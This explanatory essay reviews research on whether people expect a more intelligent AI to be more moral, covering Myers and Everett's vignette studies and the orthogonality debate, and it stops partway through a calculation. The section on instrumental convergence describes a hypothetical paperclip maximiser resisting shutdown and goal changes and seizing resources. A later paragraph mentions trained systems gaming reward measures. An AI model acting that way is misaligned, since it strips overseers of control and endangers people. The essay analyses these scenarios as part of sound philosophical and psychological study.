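# Whether the public expects a more intelligent AI to be a more moral one

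## The moral judgments people can make about an AI

Psychologists have begun to study whether people expect an AI that is quickly becoming generally intelligent to become good as well. General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across most kinds of task, and an AI that has it is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Simon Myers and Jim Everett studied the question most directly in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants from the United Kingdom. In one study, participants read about a fictional system called OmegaAGI, which a breakthrough in machine learning had turned into "a real autonomous agent that is rapidly becoming super intelligent". They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they thought it was.

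Whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral matters in practice, because someone who assumes that a smarter machine will also be kinder has less reason to ask what its makers did to keep it safe. The question also relates to a philosophical dispute, since defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. To find out what people expect, we first need to know what they mean by "moral", because the word covers at least three different judgments.

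### Agency, status and goodness

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to bear responsibility for it. Something has moral status, which some researchers call moral patiency, if its interests count and others can wrong it. Moral goodness is a disposition to act well. An adult swindler, for example, has full moral agency and moral status but very little moral goodness.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much moral agency and moral status people ascribe to actual machines. They analysed the answers of 975 US adults, who each saw short descriptions and pictures of 13 entities. These were drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. To measure moral agency, they asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to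 be held responsible for a bad outcome. Their questions about moral status included how wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity.

The AIs ranked differently on moral agency and moral status. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car had the highest moral agency of the AIs, roughly level with a chimpanzee but below a corporation. Jennie, a robot dog, had the highest moral status of the AIs but still scored below an ant. A Roomba vacuum cleaner ranked last among the AIs on both.

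These machines make it easier to see that a person can make one of the judgments without the others. Someone might hold a self-driving car responsible for hitting a cyclist while thinking that it drives badly and seeing nothing wrong in scrapping it. The same person might feel that it is wrong to kick Jennie, yet never blame Jennie for tripping someone up or praise it for its character. A nurse might call a program good because it reliably assigns hospital beds fairly and never puts a patient at risk, yet still blame the hospital for any failure and see nothing wrong in deleting the program. Goodness in the full sense may require agency, since a thing that cannot do wrong arguably earns no credit for doing right, but plenty of agents are not good.

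Researchers also disagree about what agency requires. *Questioning origins*, a paper on the evolution of morality, describes a spectrum of answers, from the abilities behind helpful behaviour to the capacity for practical reasoning. A machine that dependably helps people might count as a moral agent by the first standard but fall well short of the second.

The distinction between moral agency and moral goodness matters most for a question about rising intelligence. Myers and Everett adapt it from *What We Do When We Define Morality*, by the developmental psychologist Audun Dahl (2023). They write that attributing morality to an agent can mean recognising that it has the capacity for moral reasoning and action, or judging it to be morally good, that is, motivated to act on moral concerns. Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional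 Distinction* credits William Frankena with separating two senses of "moral". In one, the word expresses approval and is the opposite of "immoral". In the other, a judgment is moral because it belongs to morality rather than to, say, etiquette.

Dahl argues more broadly that psychologists should say which phenomena they mean before they theorise about them, because otherwise theories of "morality" end up explaining different things. His own definition covers obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, and the reasoning, judgments, emotions and actions that arise from those concerns. The definition does not require that a person who has such concerns act on them well.

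Myers had already taken a side in this debate. In *Reply to Dahl*, Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023) argued that most research in moral psychology does not need a single definition of morality, and that psychologists may properly study whatever people call "moral", and when and why they call it that. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, a paper on young children, contains the standard worry about this approach, which is that if morality is whatever people label as moral, researchers cannot easily tell a disagreement about facts from a disagreement about words.

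The dispute affects how the questionnaires should be read. In their early studies, Myers and Everett explained the word to participants, asking how far the AI would support "the same kinds of ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important". They later dropped the explanation and simply asked how moral the agent was. A participant who answers "5" to the bare question could mean that the AI understands right and wrong, that it wants to do right, or some blend of the two. This ambiguity is tolerable if the aim is to capture the everyday concept, but much less so if the aim is to find out whether people are making a mistake. It would hardly be surprising if a more intelligent system grasped moral norms better, but the expectation that it will care more needs much more defending. The definition of morality in the vignettes that followed has the same ambiguity, because it combines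 the ability to make good decisions with caring about others. Myers and Everett did not separate the two until their last three studies, which replaced the single question with separate ones on moral competence (knowing norms, predicting outcomes, justifying actions) and moral motivation (caring about harm, help and fairness).

### Competence and warmth

Social psychologists have found that people judge one another on two broad dimensions: a person's intentions, such as whether they mean harm, and their ability to carry those intentions out. *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* lists several pairs of names for these dimensions, including communion and agency, warmth and competence, and morality and competence, and treats the pairs as roughly equivalent. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* cites a finding that warmth and competence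 account for almost 82% of the variation in people's overall impressions of others they know well. More recent work divides the first dimension into sociable warmth and morality, which includes honesty, and Myers and Everett note that morality carries particular weight when people form an impression.

Psychologists treat warmth and competence as separable partly because meaning well and being able are different things, and partly because stereotypes so often rate a group higher on one than the other. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* gives the examples of lawyers, whom people see as competent but cold, and housewives, whom they see as warm but less competent. When people compare two targets, the one they rate higher on one dimension may get a lower rating on the other, a pattern that *The many faces of compensation* calls dimensional compensation. *Expected Hierarchical Integration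 Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group* describes a study in which French and Belgian participants agreed that the French were competent and not very warm, and that the Belgians were the other way round.

Yet ratings of the two often rise together. The usual explanation is a halo effect, in which a favourable view of someone on one trait improves ratings of their other traits. *Too old to telework?*, a study of hiring bias, found that warmth and competence were so strongly correlated that their separate effects shrank when both were included in the same statistical model. In 2018 experiments by Stellar and Willer, described by Myers and Everett, people judged those who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

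A correlation between how intelligent and how moral people think an AI is cannot show whether one belief causes the other. People may infer that an AI is moral because they think it is clever, or that it is clever because they think it is moral, or they may just like AI. To find out whether information about intelligence changes beliefs about morality, a researcher has to vary only the AI's intelligence. Higher intelligence could make an AI seem more moral or less. *Beyond the Machine*, a theoretical paper on why people humanise AI, proposes that competence generally makes an AI more attractive to users, but that a very competent AI which acts on its own may look domineering and manipulative.

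### General intelligence, autonomy and superintelligence in a vignette

Specialists use "general" to distinguish broad intelligence from narrow skill. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe in an essay on the ethics of AI that people regarded chess as the height of intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A machine that can only play chess does not have general intelligence. An autonomous system pursues goals and takes actions without a person directing each step. A system could have a wide range of abilities without being autonomous, if it did nothing until somebody typed a request. A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

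Survey participants read about all this in only a paragraph or two. In the AGI study by Myers and Everett, the first text introduced OmegaAI as a basic first step towards an AGI, no better than current systems and worse at some tasks. After giving their first ratings, about half the participants read that a breakthrough had made it "astoundingly better" at acquiring knowledge, solving advanced problems and "autonomously engaging in many different tasks". (The others read about a breakthrough in its morality.) The text then described the system as a real autonomous agent on its way to becoming super intelligent, without defining super intelligence.

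Participants also compared the AI's general intelligence with a human's, on a scale from −3 (much less) through 0 (equal) to +3 (much more). Their average rating rose sharply, from −1.48 to 0.45, but ended only a little above human level, far below what philosophers mean by superintelligence. The study's results therefore concern an AI that people imagined as about as intelligent as themselves and improving fast. The text also changed the breadth of the system's abilities, its independence and the speed of its progress all at once, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these changes affected people's answers. In some of the later studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards.

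### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they rely on. Either can exist without the other. A patient may confide in a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, or refuse to use a sound one. Myers and Everett argue that an AI deserves trust only if it cares, to some extent, about the things people care about and is motivated to act morally. Theories of trust build on the two dimensions already described. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, for example, distinguishes meeting users' functional needs from showing good intentions towards them. A navigation app that always finds the fastest road but secretly sells its users' location data would meet their functional needs without showing good intentions.

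In their studies, Myers and Everett asked participants to what extent the agent "would be trustworthy". The answers measure how trustworthy people think an agent is, not whether it deserves their trust. They also do not directly measure behaviour, since a person can rate an agent as highly trustworthy and still decline to rely on it. As a next step, Myers and Everett suggest trust games, in which participants would have something at stake.

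### How the experiments work

Participants in these studies read short descriptions called vignettes. Vignettes let a researcher present an AI that does not exist yet and change one sentence about it at a time, but participants have only a brief description to judge. After reading, participants answered most questions on a seven-point scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"). A 4 may not mean quite the same thing for a machine as for a person, because some people may take the midpoint to be an average AI and others an average human. Myers and Everett therefore added questions that asked participants to compare the AI with a human or an average person.

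Researchers can use two designs to test whether describing an agent as intelligent affects people's judgments of it. The first randomly assigns each participant to read one version of a description, then compares the groups. One of the Myers and Everett studies gave each participant a single description of either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whom experts had supposedly assessed as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. In the second, called an augmentation design, participants rate an agent, read that one of its traits has sharply increased (in Tom's case, because he took a pill), and rate it again. This design detects smaller effects because participants serve as their own baseline. However, the increase is obvious to participants, and some may change their second rating because they sense that the researchers expect it. Agreement between the two designs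 is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone.

The researchers also preregistered all nine studies, publicly recording their plans before they began. This makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result they like, though it doesn't make the vignettes more realistic. The plans included attention checks, which reduced the sample in Myers and Everett's AGI study from 400 people to 332.

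Finally, there is the size of an effect. With enough participants even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test, so researchers also report Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average.) Take some invented numbers. One group reads about a dull AI and rates its morality at 3.0 on average, another reads about a clever AI and gives it 3.6, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.5. Then

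*d* = (3.6 − 3.0) / 1.5 = 0.4.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect lies between small and medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the second group gave a higher score than the average of the first. Both averages are still below the midpoint of 4, and an effect of this size can occur even if most people think neither AI is particularly moral.

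For their before-and-after results, Myers and Everett divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the same people gave both ratings and the average again rose by 0.6, a standard deviation of 1.0 for their changes would give a *d* of 0.6 for an identical rise on the scale. A larger *d* in an augmentation study than in a comparison between groups therefore does not by itself show that people drew a stronger conclusion.

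## Arguments over whether greater intelligence brings better values

Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence brings goodness with it, and the answer partly determines whether it is a mistake to conclude that a more intelligent AI will be more moral. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence need not bring goodness.

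### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

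This definition leaves out much of what people call reason. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

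Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. His restricted version is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal that is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For the AIs that people could actually build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence barely constrains what an agent's goals could be.

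One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose we connect it to a less intelligent machine with some goal, G. Before each decision, the machine asks the Oracle what would happen under each option, then picks the option that best achieves G. The pair pursues G with superhuman skill, whatever G is. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence guarantees goodness has to explain why nobody could build this pair. They might reply that a superintelligent Oracle would refuse to help with an evil goal, but they would need to show that skill at prediction is enough to make a system refuse.

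### Possibility, independence and likely divergence

People who cite the thesis often mean something stronger. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that they tend to run together:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals.
- **Independence:** learning how intelligent an AI is tells us nothing, or almost nothing, about its goals.
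- **Likely divergence:** among the AIs that people actually build, there is a substantial chance that some will be highly intelligent without having good goals.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that divergence is possible. The essay points out that this barely supports the claim that divergence is likely, because likelihood depends on how people build AI and what happens when they do. Its author also ran two small online polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the first question was ambiguous, but the polls suggest that even people familiar with the thesis disagree on what it means.

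The possibility claim is compatible with a strong positive correlation between intelligence and good behaviour. Imagine that developers give careful moral training to 90% of highly capable AIs but only 50% of weak ones. Suppose also that 80% of AIs with this training behave well, compared with 20% of those without it, however capable they are. The share of capable AIs that behave well is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

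while the share of weak ones is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

In this imaginary world, capability is a useful sign of good behaviour but does not cause it. But if we learn that an AI had no moral training, the chance that it behaves well is 20%, whether it is capable or weak.

Myers and Everett accept that the thesis allows for a correlation between intelligence and goals, and they attribute the one they see in current systems largely to deliberate safety work. Yet they also write that, under the thesis, an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals. That would follow if intelligence and goals were independent, but the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. If developers reliably put more safety work into their most capable systems, an AI's intelligence is some evidence about its goals.

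A correlation could also have deeper causes. The essay suggests that it may be impossible, or much harder, to model social behaviour without acquiring a genuine sense of social responsibility. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes a similar hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, so removing the second ability would damage the first. If he is right, an evil superintelligence might be possible but rare. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one with human values.

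### Why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could be very dangerous, because agents with very different final goals often have reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals. He calls this instrumental convergence.

1. It can make more paperclips if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
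2. It will make more of them if it still has the same goal next year, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.
3. Better planning and better technology would raise its output, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. Paperclips require matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire more of each. No number of paperclips is enough, so this reason doesn't run out.
5. People might switch it off or change its goal, and they and their cities are made of usable matter. In many situations it would therefore have a reason to get rid of them.

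None of these steps requires the AI to hate people, and the same reasoning applies to goals other than making paperclips, such as calculating the digits of pi. Even an AI whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, if it lost nothing by doing so.

Bostrom acknowledges that an AI with equally powerful rivals might gain little by trying to seize resources, and that in some circumstances the best way to get more paperclips would be to help people. But if the AI came to expect more paperclips from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change immediately. Even after years of watching it help, people would not know whether it cared about them, because they would have seen only how it behaves when helping serves its goal.

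Instrumental convergence is a claim about what an agent would have reason to do. It assumes the agent has a stable goal and the power to act on it, so it applies much less to a program that performs one bounded task and then stops.

### The case that intelligence leads to goodness

The opposing view is easiest to assess as an argument with three premises.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A good enough reasoner will discover them.
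3. Anyone who recognises a moral reason is moved to act on it.

Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent AI will be moved to act morally.

Philosophers who link reason with goodness rely on different parts of this argument. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. This is a very strong version of the claim that recognising a moral reason moves people, since it rules out seeing what is right and giving in to temptation. Applying his view to AI also requires assuming that a more intelligent machine would acquire moral knowledge. According to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Kant thought that more rational beings would have both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it. He based morality on rationality itself, so he did not need moral truths that exist apart from reason. However, rationality in his sense is more than the skill at planning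 that Bostrom calls intelligence.

Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency. He argued that every agent must accept a principle that requires it to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them, and it contradicts itself if it denies that right to others. Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai has used this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. If the argument succeeds, good reasoning is enough to discover morality, without any moral facts beyond the requirements of consistency. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity, but it can plan to get some without believing that anyone owes it any. The argument also works only if the agent cares about contradictions of this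 kind. Bostrom observes in a different context that agents have no general reason to remove harmless inconsistencies from their beliefs.

The most complete version of the argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), these truths can be known, and sincerely judging that you ought to do something necessarily motivates you to do it (motivational internalism). Dung attributes this version to the mathematician Olle Häggström and notes that its premises have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected or leaned against it.

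The argument works only if realism and internalism are both true. Based on these figures alone, anywhere from about 7% to 41% of specialists could favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller than if the two opinions were unrelated.

### Could a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon reach a related conclusion without defending a full theory of morality. They examine a common argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival because it would be beyond human control and could have any goal. They think these two premises are true only under different meanings of "intelligence". An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The claim that an AI could have any goal holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal an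 agent already has. Humans, who have general intelligence, can reconsider their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and then act differently. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent being could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about superintelligence imagine that such a program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. They do not imagine it realising that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can think about the world beyond the board would stop short of questioning its goal.

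Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could question its goal, but would need some standard by which to judge the alternatives. If a paperclip maximiser considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would still have its old goal, so it would judge both options by how many paperclips they would lead to. It would almost always keep the goal it had. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The maximiser would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

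The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is a fair answer about the imaginary machine, but it stipulates what the machine's goal was all along. It doesn't show whether the AIs that people build will have such rigid goals or, like many humans, vague goals that are open to revision. Müller and Cannon's argument is more persuasive for AIs with revisable goals, but even then it requires that reflection lead to good goals and not merely different ones.

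### Dung's reply and the internalist

Dung replies to Müller and Cannon, and to Railton, that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral understanding. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human and write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will usually have no instrumental reason to replace that goal with the one it knows to be right. In a short summary of his paper, Dung gives the example of a person who wants their football team to win. Losing that desire would be bad for the goal, because the person might then join the other side.

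Dung's reply works well against people who argue only from a superintelligence's ability to reason about morality. They have shown that it would probably know what is right, but not that it would care. The reply does not work against internalists, because Dung assumes that something can motivate an agent only if it serves a goal the agent already has. Internalists deny this. They hold that judging that killing people is wrong is enough to create a motive not to do it, whatever the agent wanted before.

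Dung therefore has a separate reply to internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and never feel any inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They would also have to say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

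This second reply succeeds against internalism as a theory of what counts as a moral judgment. The internalist's only remaining option is to argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to make genuine moral judgments, not just produce the right sentences. The dispute is then over whether a good enough reasoner will discover moral truths, where discovering them includes whatever makes a judgment sincere. Bostrom argues that even if fully rational agents must understand and follow moral truths, a system could lack the faculty this requires and still be superb at prediction and planning. An internalist might object that such a system is not really intelligent, but this is a disagreement over the word "intelligent" and would not make the system safe.

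A moral judgment may also motivate someone too weakly to make them act. Someone who sincerely believes they ought to give their savings to charity may feel some desire to do so and still spend the money on a car. Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many think other motives can outweigh moral ones. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motivation.

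Dung does not claim to have proved the orthogonality thesis, but he offers evidence for it from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score as high as possible on a measure its developers choose. Developers can apply much the same method to very different measures, and systems sometimes become very good at meaningless ones. Game-playing programs, for example, have moved endlessly in circles because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any measure to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some measures would work, broad intelligence might limit a system's goals after all. It is also less clear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

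### When the inference is reasonable

People may expect intelligence and goodness to go together because they think they have seen this in other people. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg a striking exception. Armstrong, by contrast, lists scientists who behaved appallingly, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii. Neither set of examples is representative, and many of the scientists who fled Germany were Jewish and had reasons to leave that did not depend on their intelligence.

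Even a well-established correlation between intelligence and better values in people would be weak evidence about AI. Humans have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and most grow up among others who teach them to be considerate. Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. The correlation might depend on something that humans share and an AI lacks.

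Someone who expects a more intelligent AI to be morally better could be reasoning well. They might mean only that it will understand moral norms better, which even defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept. They might have carefully considered reasons for accepting the realist and internalist argument, which is disputable but not an obvious mistake. Or they might believe that the companies able to build the most capable systems also work hardest to make them behave well. That belief could be false, but it is the right kind of reason because it concerns what shapes an AI's goals.

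The inference fails when people treat intelligence as a substitute for this work. Myers and Everett warn that people could be roughly right about today's AIs for the wrong reasons, and would then be wrong if competition led companies to spend less on safety or if somebody released a capable model without safety training. In the imaginary market described earlier, people who learned that a capable AI had received no moral training would still expect it to behave well 74% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.

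The philosophical case for expecting a more intelligent AI to have better values is weakest in the studies where Myers and Everett defined intelligence only as success at achieving goals, because even Müller and Cannon accept that intelligence in that sense can go with any goal. Participants who still expected better motives could defend their answer by assuming that the AI's developers had improved its values as well as its abilities. Researchers could test for that assumption by describing two equally intelligent AIs, telling participants that the developers of only one had tried to make it moral, and comparing the ratings.

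## Experiments that tell people an AI has become more intelligent

People expect a more intelligent AI to be somewhat more moral, but still less moral than a person. Myers and Everett found both results in each of the six studies in which they asked a single general question about an AI's morality. These were four pilot studies, A to D, and the first two main studies, 1a and 1b. Of the 2,833 participants, 1,406 read about an AI's intelligence, and the others read about an AI's morality or about Tom, the human character.

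### What participants read

Pilot A was about AI in general. One group read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than the cleverest human, possibly quite soon, and that chatbots' ability to answer new questions was an unprecedented breakthrough. The other group read that AI would never be smart the way people are, and that chatbots just repeat words without understanding them. Everyone then rated how moral AI would be in the near future. On the seven-point scale, the first group's average was 3.20 and the second group's was 2.57.

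In Pilot B, participants read about OmegaAI, whose developers claimed it could help invent vaccines. Independent experts tested it on a disease for which scientists were already secretly trying out a vaccine. In one version of the story, OmegaAI suggested a very similar vaccine within minutes, with changes that might make it cheaper. In the other version, its answer used the right kinds of words but made almost no biological sense, and some of the proteins it mentioned did not exist. Participants gave the successful OmegaAI an average morality rating of 3.65 and the unsuccessful one 2.72.

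Pilot C was the first study to use the before-and-after design. Participants rated an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT. About half then read that a breakthrough had made it astoundingly better at acquiring knowledge and solving problems, so that it was quickly becoming super intelligent. This group then rated it again. Pilot D followed the same procedure with an AGI.

In Studies 1a and 1b, Myers and Everett dropped the stories about particular achievements and defined intelligence broadly, as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. In Study 1a, they told participants that experts had tested OmegaAI and found its intelligence extremely high or very low, and asked them to assume the experts were entirely correct. In Study 1b, OmegaAI started with very low intelligence and became much more intelligent because of an advance in machine learning.

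The table gives the average ratings. The first number in each pair is the rating for the less intelligent AI in studies that compared two groups, and the rating before the upgrade in the others.

| Study | Participants (in this comparison) | Design | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | Morality, 1 to 7 | *d* for morality | Morality compared with a human, −3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 (331) | Two groups | 4.21, 6.13 | 2.57, 3.20 | 0.48 | −1.65, −1.16 |
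| Pilot B | 374 (374) | Two groups | 3.60, 5.42 | 2.72, 3.65 | 0.63 | −1.60, −0.76 |
| Pilot C | 362 (185) | Before and after | 4.92, 5.87 | 3.22, 3.46 | 0.22 | −1.00, −0.77 |
| Pilot D | 332 (185) | Before and after | 2.93, 5.18 | 2.68, 3.12 | 0.38 | −1.55, −1.11 |
| Study 1a | 695 (146) | Two groups | 2.25, 6.24 | 2.55, 3.49 | 0.76 | −1.51, −0.76 |
| Study 1b | 739 (185) | Before and after | 2.35, 5.77 | 2.43, 3.54 | 0.78 | −1.62, −0.54 |

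All six differences in morality are statistically significant, though the evidence is much stronger in some studies than in others. Myers and Everett report Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. They treat anything above 3 as substantive evidence. The Bayes factor was 6.7 in Pilot C, 780 in Pilot A and about 15,000 in Pilot D. The nearly identical values of *d* in Studies 1a and 1b are a coincidence, because *d* is calculated differently for the two designs.

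### The AI that becomes an autonomous general intelligence

Pilot D comes closest to the scenario that worries philosophers such as Bostrom. The 185 people in its intelligence group first rated OmegaAI low on both general intelligence (2.93) and morality (2.68). After they read that it had become an autonomous agent on its way to superintelligence, their average rating of its general intelligence rose to 5.18.

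Participants' average rating of the AI's morality rose by 0.44 points, to 3.12. When they compared its morality with a human's, the average also rose by 0.44 points, from −1.55 to −1.11. The effect sizes were 0.38 and 0.45, both between small and medium.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. The *d* of 0.38 on the first question implies that the standard deviation of individual changes was about

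0.44 / 0.38 ≈ 1.2 points.

If every participant had moved by at most one point, up or down, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.9, so at least some participants changed their rating by two points or more. The rise of 0.44 is an average of these larger changes, small changes and, very probably, no change at all. It therefore does not show that the typical participant became slightly more confident in the AI's morality.

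Participants also disagreed about whether intelligence and morality go together. After the upgrade, those who rated the AGI as more intelligent tended to rate it as more moral, but the correlation was only 0.21. Differences in perceived intelligence therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in perceived morality.

The other 147 participants in Pilot D read that the breakthrough had improved the AGI's moral understanding and that the AGI was becoming "super moral". Their ratings of its morality rose by 2.18 points, from 2.49 to 4.67. Reading about greater intelligence raised perceived morality by about a fifth as much, which is noticeable for a text that never mentions morality, but small enough to show that participants clearly distinguished between the two traits.

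The AGI's new autonomy may also have affected its ratings. It was rated less moral than the chatbot-like AI in Pilot C (3.12 compared with 3.46), possibly because people are wary of a machine that acts on its own. But it was also rated less intelligent (5.18 compared with 5.87), which could explain the difference instead. Separating these explanations would require a study that changed only the AI's autonomy. An experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) did this with an imaginary assistant called Corion, but its questions were about Corion's mind, the threat it posed and how people ought to treat it, rather than how moral it was.

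### More moral than before, but less moral than a person

In all six studies, participants on average rated the more intelligent AI as less moral than a human. The AI in Study 1b came closest to the human level, at −0.54 after its upgrade. That is more than four standard errors below zero, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. The more intelligent AIs also all scored below the midpoint of 4 on the seven-point scale.

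The same participants rated these AIs as more intelligent than a human, with average ratings on that comparison ranging from 0.45 in Pilot D to 1.78 in Pilot A. Yet they rated the AIs as morally worse than a human, which suggests that they did not judge morality by intelligence alone. Greater intelligence seems to improve people's moral view of an AI, but they start with a much lower view of AIs than of humans, and in these six studies even very high intelligence was not enough to close the gap.

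People generally give an AI high marks for morality when they are told directly that it is moral. In Study 1a, participants who learned that OmegaAI was extremely high in morality rated it 0.79 points above the average person, and in Study 1b they rated it 0.89 points above after a moral upgrade. The chatbot-like AI in Pilot C scored 0.42 points above the average person. Only the AGI in Pilot D did not score higher than humans, at 0.11 points below. The wording may be responsible. The moral upgrade in Pilot C made the AI better at caring about people's welfare, whereas the one in Pilot D made it better at considering moral problems and recognising which actions would avoid harm, which a reader could accept while still doubting that the AGI cared.

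Other researchers have found a similar gap between people and machines. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, an experiment on how a robot's appearance affects moral judgments, participants looked at a picture of a human or a robot and answered almost the same question, "How moral do you think the agent you see in the picture is?" They rated the human as more moral than every robot, before reading about any of the robots' decisions.

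The meaning of a low rating is less clear. The scale runs from "Not at all" moral to "Very much", with no separate option for evil. Someone who thinks OmegaAI has no morals either way, like a pocket calculator, would choose 1, and someone who thinks it is malicious might too. The rise from 2.68 to 3.12 in Pilot D could mean that people began to see the AGI as having a good character, or that they began to see it as having a character at all.

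Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion" of intelligence. Their participants expected an AI's morality to improve as its intelligence did, but still rated the improved AI's morality as mediocre. The phrase could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the public considers intelligent machines good. The worry that people will trust a machine because it is intelligent still applies, since even a mistaken belief that its morality has improved could make them less careful. But quoting the expected improvement without the mediocre rating gives a misleading picture of what people believe.

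### Whether it matters how capable the AI already was

In the before-and-after studies, morality ratings rose least in Pilot C, where OmegaAI was already as good as current models (3.22 to 3.46, *d* = 0.22). They rose most in Study 1b, where OmegaAI began with very low intelligence (2.43 to 3.54, *d* = 0.78). The ratings after the upgrade were almost the same in both studies, so the rises differed mainly because OmegaAI's starting rating was lower in Study 1b.

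The simplest explanation is that participants in Study 1b saw a much bigger gain in intelligence. Their average intelligence rating went up by 3.42 points, whereas in Pilot C, where people already thought that OmegaAI was fairly clever, it went up by only 0.95. We can divide the rise in morality by the rise in intelligence to see how much morality an AI gained for each point of intelligence:

- Pilot C: 0.24 / 0.95 ≈ 0.25
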